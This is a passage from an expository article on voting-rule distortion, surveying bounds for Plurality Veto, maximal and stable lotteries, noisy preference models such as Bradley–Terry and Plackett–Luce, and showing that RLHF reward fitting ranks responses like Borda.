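Averaging over everyone shows that C(w) is at most C(x) plus the average of d(x, v(i)). Each alternative receives exactly as many vetoes as first places, so the average of d(x, v(i)) equals the average distance from x to people's favourites. Person j's favourite is no farther from j than x is, so it is at most 2d(j, x) from x. The average distance from x to people's favourites is therefore at most 2C(x), which gives C(w) ≤ 3C(x).

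Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah had looked directly for a winner that allows such a pairing of people with first places, and the vetoes produce one automatically. But Rossi (2026) points out in *Regularizing the Veto Core* that the order of voting can matter. On the 90 ballots, a, b and c start with 30 points each, and each group of voters brings one of them to zero. If the a group votes first, followed by the b group and then the c group, b wins. If the order is b, c, a, then c wins. Alternative d never wins, because it has no first places.

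Kizilkaya and Kempe removed the dependence on order by letting everyone veto at once, at a steady rate. Their version can declare a tie between two alternatives even when everyone prefers the same one. Rossi fixes this by adding the same tiny amount to every starting score. The amount has to shrink as the electorate grows, or the distortion may rise above 3. Starting scores that give more weight to lower positions on the ballot also weaken the guarantee. If second places count as much as first places, the bound on distortion rises to 5.

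### Lotteries below 3

The simplest good lottery, random dictatorship, picks the favourite of a randomly drawn person. The proof for Plurality Veto works here with almost no change. If i and j are different people, i's distance to j's favourite is at most d(i, x) + 2d(j, x). If i's own ballot is drawn, the distance is at most d(i, x), which lowers the average slightly. The distortion is 3 − 2/n for n people, or 2.98 for 100. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) cites a bound by Kempe of 3 − 2/m for m alternatives, which can be much lower when m is small.

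Ashish Goel, Anilesh Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured in 2017 that the best possible lottery achieves a distortion of 2. Two groups independently disproved this. Haripriya Pulyassary and Chaitanya Swamy found an example with seven alternatives that forces a distortion of 2.063. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan built a family of examples that approaches 2.1126 as the number of alternatives grows, and nobody has raised that lower bound since.

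Getting below 3 was harder. A lottery over people's first choices can't do it when the electorate is large, and neither can a lottery based only on pairwise win rates, such as a maximal lottery. In 2024, Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Hongxun Wu reached a distortion of 2.753 by mixing a maximal lottery with another rule. That rule narrows down the alternatives by their pairwise win rates and then picks a random person's favourite among those left, even if it is nobody's first choice overall.

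Two papers reached 2.5 in August 2026 with the same, simpler mixture: Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*. Half of the probability comes from a maximal lottery. The other half comes from the simultaneous veto process, but instead of electing the last survivor, the rule draws each alternative with probability proportional to its average score over the whole process. On the cycle profile, the two halves are:

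| Lottery | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Veto lottery | 44.6% | 39.8% | 15.6% |
| Equal mix | 47.3% | 29.9% | 22.8% |

### Why opposite weaknesses cancel

Ye gives a profile on which each half can go wrong, but not in the same space. A larger camp has 51% of the people and a smaller camp 49%. Each camp contains many small groups, and every group has its own favourite. The second choice is x throughout the larger camp and y throughout the smaller one. The full rankings are:

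- Larger camp: own favourite, x, y, the rest of the camp's favourites, the other camp's favourites.
- Smaller camp: own favourite, y, the rest of the camp's favourites, x, the other camp's favourites.

Alternative x beats y by 51 to 49 and beats every favourite, so the maximal lottery always picks x. The veto lottery picks only favourites, because no voter ranks any other alternative first.

These rankings are consistent with a space in which the smaller camp, its favourites and y are all at one point. Alternative x and the larger camp's favourites are at a second point one unit away, and the larger camp is halfway between the two. Alternative y is the best choice, and picking x makes the total distance from the voters almost three times as large. The veto lottery divides its probability about equally between the two points.

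In another, everyone is at distance 1 from y and from every option they rank above y, and at distance 3 from everything else. Option x is then at distance 1 from 51% of the people, but each favourite is at distance 1 from only one small group.

| Space | Maximal lottery | Veto lottery | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camps live apart | 2.92 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Everyone is equally far from y | 1.98 | nearly 3 | nearly 2.49 |

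As the camps approach equal size, the mixture's ratio approaches 2.5 in both spaces. Putting more weight on either half would raise the ratio in one of them. Ye shows that this holds even if the weights depend on the ballots.

The general proof uses a result by Charikar and colleagues that identifies the worst spaces for any given rankings. These spaces put everyone as close to the best alternative x as their rankings allow and the other alternatives as far away as possible. For each distance t, let r be the share of people more than t/2 from x, and let ℓ be the chance that a random person is more than t farther from the drawn alternative than from x. Adding up r over all t gives 2C(x), and adding up ℓ gives the amount by which the lottery's expected cost exceeds C(x). So if ℓ ≤ λr for every t, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

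For a maximal lottery, ℓ is at most r and also at most 1/2. For the veto lottery, ℓ is at most r². When r is small, alternatives far from x have few first places, and the people who rank them at the bottom soon veto those points away. The equal mixture therefore has

ℓ ≤ ½ (r² + min(r, ½)) ≤ ¾ r

which gives a distortion of 1 + 2 × ¾ = 2.5. The second inequality is an equality at r = 1/2 and at r = 1. These correspond to the two spaces above, with half the people away from the best alternative in one and everybody away from it in the other.

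### The record after August 2026

Later in August, Shah lowered the bound to 2.1441 without mixing separate rules. He started from stable k-lotteries, which are closely related to the stable lotteries over committees described earlier. In a stable k-lottery, the chance that a random person prefers any given challenger to all of k independent draws from the lottery is at most 1/(k + 1). With k = 1 this is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship. Shah made the number of draws random, choosing among 1, 2, 9 and 10, and required a single lottery to be stable on average over that choice. He also proved that no fixed distribution over the number of draws can bring the distortion of such lotteries down to 2.136.

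The lowest upper bound is 2.1248, from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026). If a person prefers the challenger to a share r of the lottery, the challenger beats k independent draws with probability rᵏ. Cai and colleagues replace rᵏ with a general increasing function g(r), which sets how much weight the rule gives to different parts of a ranking, and search for the function with the lowest distortion. They show that no such function gets below 2.1232. Fujii and colleagues later still put the distortion of the best possible lottery between 2.1126 and 2.1248.

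Shah obtained his proofs with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, guiding it closely and checking the results himself. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to the same model and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Both papers use computer programs to check their final inequalities.

### Less information and less randomness

All of these bounds are for rules that receive complete rankings. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, study rules that receive only the win rate for each pair of alternatives. Different profiles can have the same win rates, and such a rule must pick the same winner for all of them. They use a construction with 17 alternatives to show that no deterministic rule of this kind can guarantee distortion below 3.1828. Their rule achieves 3.8284.

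| What the rule receives | Best deterministic rule | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Every person's ranking | 3 | 2.1126 to 2.1248 |
| Frequencies of the rankings of each triple | 3 to 3.8284 | 2.333 |
| Win rate for each pair | 3.1828 to 3.8284 | 3 |
| Only the majority winner of each pair | 5 or less | 4 |

The loss from keeping only win rates is modest. For lotteries, information about triples recovers most of it. A stable 2-lottery, which uses only how often each alternative is the favourite among three, has distortion 7/3. Cai and colleagues prove that this is the lowest distortion possible with information about triples.

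Majority voting can lose far more welfare when alternatives arrive one at a time and each newcomer runs against the incumbent. Fujii and colleagues place half the people at 0 on a line and half at 1, with alternatives arriving at 0, 2, −2, 4, −4, .... Each newcomer is no farther than the incumbent from half of the people, and wins if ties go to newcomers. The winners move steadily away from everyone, and after T alternatives the distortion is 2T − 1. Requiring a larger majority to replace the incumbent reduces the distortion to the order of √T. Drawing one person at random and following that person's preference in every contest keeps it at 3, provided that later alternatives don't depend on who won earlier.

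Voters may also object to a complicated lottery, particularly one that could elect someone most of them find unacceptable. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) study a more transparent procedure that publishes a short list, possibly with repeated names, and draws one name uniformly at random. They prove that a list of some fixed length is enough to bring distortion below 3, however many people and alternatives there are, though they don't say by how much. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (2026) reports that such lists can bring distortion as close to 2.5 as desired, with a length that depends only on the accuracy wanted. Every alternative that a maximal lottery can select has distortion below 8.13, which limits the welfare loss from an unlucky draw.

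### Rules for both models

Rules designed for one model can fail badly in the other. The harmonic and stable lottery rules from the previous section draw uniformly from all the alternatives half the time. If every voter is located at alternative a and some other alternative is far away, the total distance from the voters to a is zero, but the expected total distance to the alternative drawn is positive, so the metric distortion is infinite.

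Plurality Veto has the opposite problem. Suppose that 49 people rank a, c, b, another 50 rank b, c, a, and one person ranks c, a, b. If the last person vetoes first and the 49 go next, b loses all its points. The 50 then remove all of a's points and, last of all, c's only point, so c wins even though only one person ranks it first. The unit-sum distortion of c is 151, compared with 3.97 for b, the plurality winner.

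Shah reports that in 2023 he, Gkatzelis and Mohamad Latifian designed deterministic and randomized rules that each have near-optimal guarantees for both utilities and distances. Someone who doubts that preferences follow distances can therefore use such a rule without giving up the unit-sum guarantee.

### What the distance assumption rules out

For any two people i and j and any two alternatives x and y, the triangle inequality requires

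d(j, y) ≤ d(j, x) + d(i, x) + d(i, y)

If i and j both like x, and i also likes y, then j must like y fairly well. For example, if i and j are each at distance 1 from x, and i is at distance 1 from y, then j is at most 3 away from y.

Opinions need not work like this. Suppose that a language model writes two versions of a joke, x and y. Of 100 people, 51 are happy with either but slightly prefer x, while 49 like y but find x offensive. Majority rule picks x, which bothers 49 people a lot, over y, which bothers nobody, so its ratio is infinite. This can't happen in the metric model. The 51 would be at distance zero from both versions, which would put the versions at the same point, and the 49 would have to like x too.

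Cai and colleagues, in their work on stable voting rules, defend the model on the ground that the space is unknown, so a rule with low distortion has to do well in every space that fits the rankings. This suggests that the rule gives reasonable results even if no particular space describes reality. They also cite a result that a rule with distortion D for average cost has distortion of at most D + 2 for many other measures, including the cost to the worst-off person. But the defence doesn't cover preferences that fit no space, such as those in the joke example.

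A low cost ratio also doesn't ensure a large share of the available welfare. Take any unit-sum utilities and define each cost as 1 minus the utility. One person's costs for any two alternatives then add up to at least 1, and no single cost exceeds 1. The inequality above therefore holds, so every unit-sum example from the previous section is also a metric example. A rule with metric distortion 3 guarantees only that 1 − W(w) ≤ 3(1 − W(x)), which is true of any winner when the best alternative has average utility of 2/3 or less. When everyone on the 90 ballots gives their whole point of utility to their favourite, alternative d has zero welfare even though it costs only 1.5 times as much as the best alternative.

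## Does noise in people's choices make the loss smaller?

People pick the worse of two options more often when the two are close in value, so noisy choices give some information about how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Exact rankings don't contain this information.

The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, expresses this in a formula. A person picks x over y with probability

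σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably choices follow utility. Choices depend only on the product of β and the utilities, so a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the utilities is fixed. In this section, utilities lie between 0 and 1, unless preferences follow distances. At β = 5, a person picks the better of two alternatives 51.2% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.01, 62.2% when they differ by 0.1, and 99.3% when they differ by 1.

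In the first section's town, where the pool won with exact ballots, 55% of residents valued the pool at 0.52 and the library at 0.48, while 45% valued only the library. At β = 5, the pool's supporters are close to tossing a coin, and its expected share of the vote is

0.55 × 0.550 + 0.45 × 0.007 = 0.305

The library now wins easily. In the other town, where the pool's supporters care strongly and the library's supporters barely care, the pool gets 75%. With noise, the two towns' ballots are no longer identical, and majority rule picks the better project in both. In the first town, majority rule picks the worse project only when β is above about 58.

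### From pairs to full rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. A person fills in the ballot from the top, choosing each next alternative from those that remain with probability proportional to e^(βu). Suppose three alternatives have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 5, the best one is ranked first 91.8% of the time, and all three are in the right order 84.9% of the time.

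The same model can also be described as the person adding an independent random error to each alternative's utility and ranking the alternatives by the totals. The result is exactly Plackett–Luce if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) with scale 1/β. At β = 5, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.26, about a quarter of the utility scale.

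In a Plackett–Luce ranking, the chance that x comes above y follows the Bradley–Terry formula, whatever other alternatives are on the ballot. But the chance that x comes first falls as alternatives are added, because each has some chance of coming first and these chances add up. If someone values one alternative at 1 and all the others at 0, then at β = 5 they rank the favourite above any given rival 99.3% of the time. Yet they rank it first only 60% of the time with 100 alternatives, and only 13% with 1,000.

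Noise also removes the infinite losses on the 90 ballots where Borda and Copeland elected d. If d is worthless to everybody and β = 5, a's supporters almost always rank a above d, and everyone else ranks the two in random order. Alternative d therefore loses to a by about 66% to 34%, and to b and c by the same margin, so neither rule picks it.

### Many answers from one person, or one answer from many

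If one person compares x with y many times and picks x with frequency p, the formula can be inverted:

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Enough answers of this kind reveal all of that person's utilities up to a constant. If everyone shares the same utilities, it doesn't matter who answers, and distortion is 1.

Comparison data for language models usually come from many people who disagree, and each of them may answer only once. The data therefore give only the win rate, which is the average of everyone's choice probabilities. If those probabilities rose linearly with the difference in utility, the win rate would give the exact difference in average utility. Gölz and colleagues cite the voting programs of Caragiannis and Procaccia as a case where this works. The sigmoid isn't linear, which is why x and y could tie in the first section's example even though y had higher welfare. At β = 5,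 they tie almost exactly if y has utility 1 for the fifth of people who care about it and x has utility 0.1 for the others, which makes welfare 0.2 for y and 0.08 for x.

Asking everyone the same question several times helps, but no fixed number of repetitions fully solves the problem. With d answers per person, we can estimate the population averages of p, p², …, pᵈ. The difference in average utility is the average of ln(p/(1 − p))/β, which is not a polynomial in p, so these averages don't determine it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that have the same distribution of d answers per person but differ in which alternative has the higher average utility. A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a related result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of annotators requires rankings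 of three or more responses, not just comparisons of pairs.

### Bounding the curve with two straight lines

Win rates limit welfare but don't determine it. Gölz and colleagues prove this by replacing the sigmoid with two straight lines that lie above it. One is the tangent at zero, with slope β/4 per unit of utility. The other is the chord from the curve's midpoint to its value at a utility difference of −1, with slope c = σ(β) − 1/2, which is never larger than β/4. At β = 5, the slopes are 1.25 and 0.493.

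Take one person and let q be the probability that they pick x over y.

- If they value x at least as much as y, the curve bends downward and lies below the tangent, so q − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)).
- If they value y more, the curve bends upward and lies below the chord, so q − 1/2 ≤ c(u(x) − u(y)).

Utilities are not negative and c is at most β/4, so both cases imply

q − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) u(x) − c u(y)

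In the first case, putting the smaller slope in front of u(y) can only raise the right-hand side. In the second, putting the larger slope in front of u(x) does the same. This inequality is linear, so it survives averaging over the population:

win rate of x against y − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) W(x) − c W(y)

Gölz and colleagues call this the linearization lemma. Exchanging x and y gives a matching lower bound on the win rate.

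If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is not negative. The welfare of y is then at most β/(4c) times that of x, and this factor is

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With two alternatives, D(β) is therefore an upper bound on the distortion of majority rule. With any number of alternatives, a maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every alternative, including the best one. Averaging the inequality over the lottery's draws shows that the best alternative's welfare is at most D(β) times the lottery's expected welfare.

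| β | Chance of picking utility 1 over utility 0 | D(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.001 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest imagining someone who picks their least preferred alternative over their favourite 1% of the time. That corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34, however many alternatives there are. With exact rankings, the best bounds were of order m² for a single winner and √m for a lottery, even under the unit-sum assumption.

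For large β, D(β) is close to β/2, so it grows without limit as choices become exact. This agrees with the earlier finding that exact rankings give no useful guarantee unless people's utilities share a common scale such as unit-sum.

The bound applies to the average over the whole population, but particular groups may do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the same factor can hold for many overlapping groups at once.

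### A population that defeats every rule

Gölz and colleagues also show that no rule can improve on D(β) when there are many alternatives and each person makes one comparison. Their example has one special alternative, a, and any number of others that are all alike. At β = 5, the population could be:

| Share of people | Utility for a | Utility for every other alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2.47% | 1 | 0 |
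| 97.53% | 0 | 0.01 |

The small group picks a over any rival 99.3% of the time, and everyone else picks it 48.75% of the time. The win rate of a is

0.0247 × 0.9933 + 0.9753 × 0.4875 = 0.500

Nobody has a preference between the other alternatives, so their win rates against one another are also 1/2. Every comparison is equally likely to go either way, so no amount of data shows which alternative is a. Yet a has a welfare of 0.0247, compared with 0.00975 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.53.

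The sigmoid gives strong preferences too little weight. A member of the small group has a preference 100 times as strong as that of anyone outside it, but this preference moves the probability only 39.5 times as far from 1/2. It is therefore underweighted by a factor of 100/39.5, or 2.53.

A rule can still pick *a* by chance. With 100 alternatives, any rule picks some alternative with probability 1% or less, and the adversary can assign the role of *a* to that alternative. The ratio is then about 2.50, and it approaches D(5) as the number of alternatives grows and this 1% limit shrinks. The bound doesn't apply with few alternatives. A uniform draw among three alternatives has distortion of at most 3, whatever the data, which is better than the maximal lottery's guarantee of 5 at β = 10.

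If people make two or more comparisons each, a rule might be able to identify alternative a from patterns in each person's answers. Someone who picks a over one rival is slightly more likely to belong to the small group. If that person's answers are independent, they pick a over a second rival 51.2% of the time, while the corresponding figure for any other alternative is exactly 50%.

Most familiar rules don't use them, and the lower bound still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser (an alternative that loses to every other by majority) a probability of at most 1/m. Raising the 0.01 very slightly turns a into a Condorcet loser and barely changes the welfare ratio. Maximal lotteries, Borda and Copeland have this property, but random dictatorship does not. Alipour and Goyal therefore describe the best possible distortion from full noisy rankings as an open problem.

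The ratio of 2.53 comes from a population with little welfare to lose, since even alternative a has an average utility of only 0.025. If two alternatives tie at β = 5, their average utilities can differ by at most about 0.21. This happens when 42% of people get utility 1 from y and none from x, while the other 58% get utility 0.35 from x and none from y. The ratio is then only 2.04. Alipour and Goyal see a weakness in the model here, because people's choices depend on differences in utility but distortion is a ratio. An alternative can therefore be many times worse than another and still get nearly half the votes when both are worth little.

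### Borda and Copeland recover

With noise, the distortion of Borda and Copeland is no longer infinite, and its bound doesn't depend on the number of alternatives.

Suppose Copeland picks w although b is the best alternative. If w beats b, the ratio is at most D(β). Otherwise, w beats some y that beats b, and applying the two-alternative bound to each win gives a bound of D(β)². Gölz and colleagues obtain the same bound for Borda by using the linearization lemma twice. Alipour and Goyal reduce the bound for both rules to 2D(β).

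The proof amounts to comparing w and b with an imaginary alternative worth 0 to everyone. Let r be this alternative's win rate against y.

- The win rate of w against y is at most r + (β/4) W(w), because the curve is never steeper than its tangent at zero.
- The win rate of b against y is at least r + c(W(b) − W(y)). By the chord, each person who prefers b to y adds at least c times the difference in utility, and nobody subtracts anything.

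Since w wins at least half of its comparisons with y and b wins at most half, (β/4) W(w) is at least c(W(b) − W(y)). Dividing by c gives

D(β) × W(w) ≥ W(b) − W(y)

The win of w over y also implies

D(β) × W(w) ≥ W(y)

Adding the two lines shows that W(b) is at most 2D(β) times W(w). The proof for Borda averages over all opponents y and uses the fact that the Borda winner's score is at least 1/2 and at least as high as b's.

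The new bound improves on the older one only when D(β) is above 2, which requires β above about 3.8. At β = 1, the older bound, D(β)², is 1.17, while the new bound is 2.16. The older bound also shows that the distortion of both rules approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The two papers assume different data. Alipour and Goyal have everyone submit a full Plackett–Luce ranking, with β at least 1, so every pair of alternatives appears equally often. Gölz and colleagues have each person compare a fixed number of pairs, and draw both members of each pair from a distribution that may strongly favour some alternatives. Borda scores then depend on which opponents an alternative happens to meet. The following population shows the effect at β = 5:

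| Share of people | Utility for a | Utility for b | Utility for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.47% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.96% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.57% | 0 | 0 | just above 0.01 |

Here a ties with b, while c narrowly beats b. If nearly all comparisons include b, c gets the highest Borda score. The welfare of c is 0.0098, compared with 0.0339 for a, a ratio of 3.48. Direct comparisons would favour a over c by 50.9% to 49.1%, but the data contain hardly any of them.

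Borda's distortion at β = 5 is therefore between 3.48 and 5.07, and for large β it is close to β, about twice the distortion of a maximal lottery. Alipour and Goyal point out that full rankings have the same effect as uneven sampling if the ballot contains many copies of b. They also show that their upper bound holds for any sampling weights.

Copeland's distortion is also close to β. Alipour and Goyal build a cycle in which w narrowly beats y, y narrowly beats b, and b beats w by a larger margin. Copeland ignores the sizes of these margins, so the three tie, and an unfavorable tie-break elects w.

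Rounding the margins limits how much they can help a deterministic rule. Alipour and Goyal construct another cycle of three alternatives, whose margins are all slightly above zero and round to the same number. Swapping the names of the alternatives leaves the rounded data unchanged, so any deterministic rule picks the worst alternative under one of the namings. The rule's distortion is then at least about 5β/8 for large β, compared with β/2 for a maximal lottery. The result holds for every fixed level of rounding, but it does not cover rules that use exact win rates.

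### Rules that rely on first places

Under Plackett–Luce, plurality does far worse than Borda and Copeland because of spoilers. Suppose that β = 5 and that 1.7% of people value alternative w at 1 and the other 99 alternatives at 0, while everyone else values w at 0 and the other 99 at 1. The majority splits its first-place votes among the 99, which get just under 1% each, so w wins with 1.03%, although every other alternative has 58 times its welfare. In a direct comparison, w would lose to any of them by about 98% to 2%.

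Random dictatorship does badly when people have different favourites but share a good second choice. If each of m − 1 equal-sized groups values its own favourite at 1 and a common compromise at slightly less, then for large β people almost always rank their favourites first. The rule therefore seldom picks the compromise, and its distortion is close to m.

The distortion of Plurality Veto also grows with m. In Alipour and Goyal's example, half the people value the best alternative at 1/2 but value a few others at 1, and the other half mildly prefer every other alternative to the best one. With enough alternatives, noise spreads the first places over so many of them that the best alternative is ranked first less often than last, and the vetoes eliminate it. The same bound applies to Pruned Plurality Veto, the deterministic rule of Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah for both utilities and distances.

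| Rule | Distortion is at least | Distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | D(β) | D(β) |
| Borda, Copeland | about β, for large β | the smaller of 2D(β) and D(β)² |
| Plurality Veto | (β ln m)/6 | no bound given |
| Plurality | about half the smaller of e^β and m | e^(2β)/β |
| Random dictatorship | about m, for large β | m × e^β |

The case against Plurality Veto is weaker than the case against plurality. The lower bound on its distortion holds only for a range of β that depends on m, and it exceeds the upper bound for Borda and Copeland only when there are more than about 400 alternatives. That is more than anyone would rank on a ballot, but a language model can easily produce that many responses to a prompt.

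### Noise when preferences follow distances

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, had already added noise to the metric model. In their version of Plackett–Luce, a person at distance d(i, x) from x and d(i, y) from y ranks x above y with probability

d(i, y)^θ / (d(i, x)^θ + d(i, y)^θ)

The parameter θ has the same role as β, and rankings are exact when θ is infinite. At θ = 2, someone who is twice as far from y as from x ranks x higher 80% of the time. This probability depends on the ratio of the distances, so it stays the same if every distance doubles. This avoids the mismatch between differences and ratios that Alipour and Goyal criticize in the utility model.

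| Rule | Exact rankings | Noisy rankings, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | at most a constant |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | at least order √m |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | order m |

Copeland does better with noise because each majority win is stronger evidence. With noise at θ = 2, a majority winner is on average at most 1.41 times as far from the voters as the loser, compared with three times without noise. A chain of two wins limits the ratio to 1.41², or about 2.

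Random dictatorship gets worse because small chances of error add up across alternatives. Suppose that one alternative is close to everyone and 100 others are ten times as far away. At θ = 2, people rank the near alternative above any given rival 99% of the time, but they rank it first only half the time. A random person's first choice is therefore 5.5 times as far away, on average, as the near alternative, while Copeland almost always picks the near one.

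For larger θ, Borda's distortion again grows with the number of alternatives m, in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ). Goyal and Sarmasarkar conclude that the classical result, which is the limit as θ goes to infinity, is too pessimistic about Borda.

### What the noise costs

D(β) approaches 1 as β approaches 0, even though at β = 0 every answer is a coin toss and the data are worthless. Less reliable answers can lead to better decisions here because distortion assumes an unlimited number of comparisons. When β is small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line over the range of people's utility differences, so win rates follow average utility closely. But all the win rates are also close to 1/2, so it takes a great many answers to tell them apart.

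In the first town, suppose that voters come at random from a large population with the same mix of preferences. The table gives roughly how many votes are needed for a 95% chance that the majority picks the library:

| β | D(β) | Expected share for the pool | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.53 | 30.5% | 15 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 40.2% | 67 |
| 0.1 | 1.001 | 48.9% | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 1.00001 | 49.9% | 590,000 |

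When β is small, dividing it by ten multiplies the number of votes needed by a hundred. The guarantee of Gölz and colleagues for a limited number of people scales the same way. It subtracts an error term from the maximal lottery's welfare, whose main part is proportional to 1/β and, apart from a logarithm, to 1/√n. The error is also larger if some alternatives seldom appear in the data. A designer who could choose the noise level would therefore not want β near 0, unless answers cost nothing to collect.

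Noise is useful only if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose instead that every resident votes for the wrong project 10% of the time, however much they care. The pool's expected share is then 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54% in both towns, so we again can't tell from the votes which project is better. Goyal and Sarmasarkar leave out the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, for a similar reason. In that model, the chance that a voter reverses a pair doesn't depend on how far the two alternatives are from the voter. Mallows and related models assume one correct ranking that everyone reports with errors, so the aim is to recover that ranking rather than to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

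## Which voting rule does reward learning apply?

Developers who train language models on human comparisons usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to the data, as though all annotators had the same utilities. When annotators disagree, the fit still gives each response a single score, so it works as a voting rule. That rule is Borda if every response can have its own score.

### From comparisons to a trained model

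Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that developers have already trained on text and example answers. This model is the reference policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes the standard procedure, which has four steps:

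1. Sample two responses to a prompt, usually from a language model.
2. Ask an annotator which response is better, and repeat this for many prompts and annotators.
3. Fit a reward model r, which scores responses, by maximum likelihood. Each choice of y over z adds −ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) to a total called the loss, and the best fit has the lowest loss. It makes the observed choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry.
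4. Train a new policy π to maximize its average reward minus τ × KL(π, π_ref).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses that the new policy produces. The number τ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the optimum is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/τ)

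When τ is small, small differences in reward change the policy a lot. Suppose that the reference policy produces two responses equally often and 55% of annotators prefer the first. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. At τ = 0.05, the new policy gives the first response 98% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges steps 3 and 4. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

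r(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The loss in step 3 depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. DPO substitutes this expression into the loss and adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model. Reward functions and their optimal policies correspond one-to-one, up to the constant, so the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the one RLHF would reach by finding the reward function with the lowest loss and then the best policy for it. In practice, the two methods can still give different results because networks have limited capacity and training stops short of the optimum.

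### Why the fitted rewards follow Borda

Take one prompt with m responses, and suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often and without limit. Let P(x, y) be the win rate of x against y, with P(x, x) = 1/2. The reward can give each response any score. Adding up the loss over all pairs and setting its derivative with respect to r(x) to zero gives

Σᵧ P(x, y) = Σᵧ σ(r(x) − r(y))

The left side sums x's actual win rates, and the right side sums the win rates that the fitted rewards predict. The best fit therefore predicts every response's average win rate correctly, although it may get individual pairs wrong.

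Let f(t) = Σᵧ σ(t − r(y)), which is the same function for every response and increases with t. By the condition, the total win rate of x equals f(r(x)), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its average win rate, or Borda score, is higher.

If one response wins all its comparisons, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows, so there is no finite optimum. Developers can add a small penalty on large rewards. The penalty adds a multiple of r(x) to the right side, which still increases with r(x), so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

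Ernst Zermelo published the matching condition in 1929 in a paper on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. They and several later authors assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and co-authors with the version closest to the one above, which doesn't need that assumption. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF with annotators who disagree.

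### A reward that belongs to nobody

Suppose 55% of annotators value response a at 1, c at 0.8 and b at 0. The other 45% value b at 1, c at 0.8 and a at 0. At β = 5, a wins 54.9% of its comparisons with b, while c wins 59.0% against a and 66.1% against b. The table gives the utilities relative to c, with the fitted reward divided by β to put it on the same scale.

| Response | First group | Second group | Population average | Fitted reward |
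|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.20 | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| b | −0.80 | +0.20 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward ranks the responses c, a, b. No annotator has that order of preference, but it happens to match the order of average utility. Strong preferences in opposite directions produce win rates near 50%, as would the weak preferences of a single person, so the gaps between the fitted rewards are only about a third of the true gaps in average utility.

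Borda often favours such compromises. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they were told to apply. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users are in this group and everyone always chooses the response they prefer, information about the grants wins only 20% of its comparisons. The reward model then gives it a lower reward than leaving it out, even if the other 20% benefit so much that including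 it has higher average utility.

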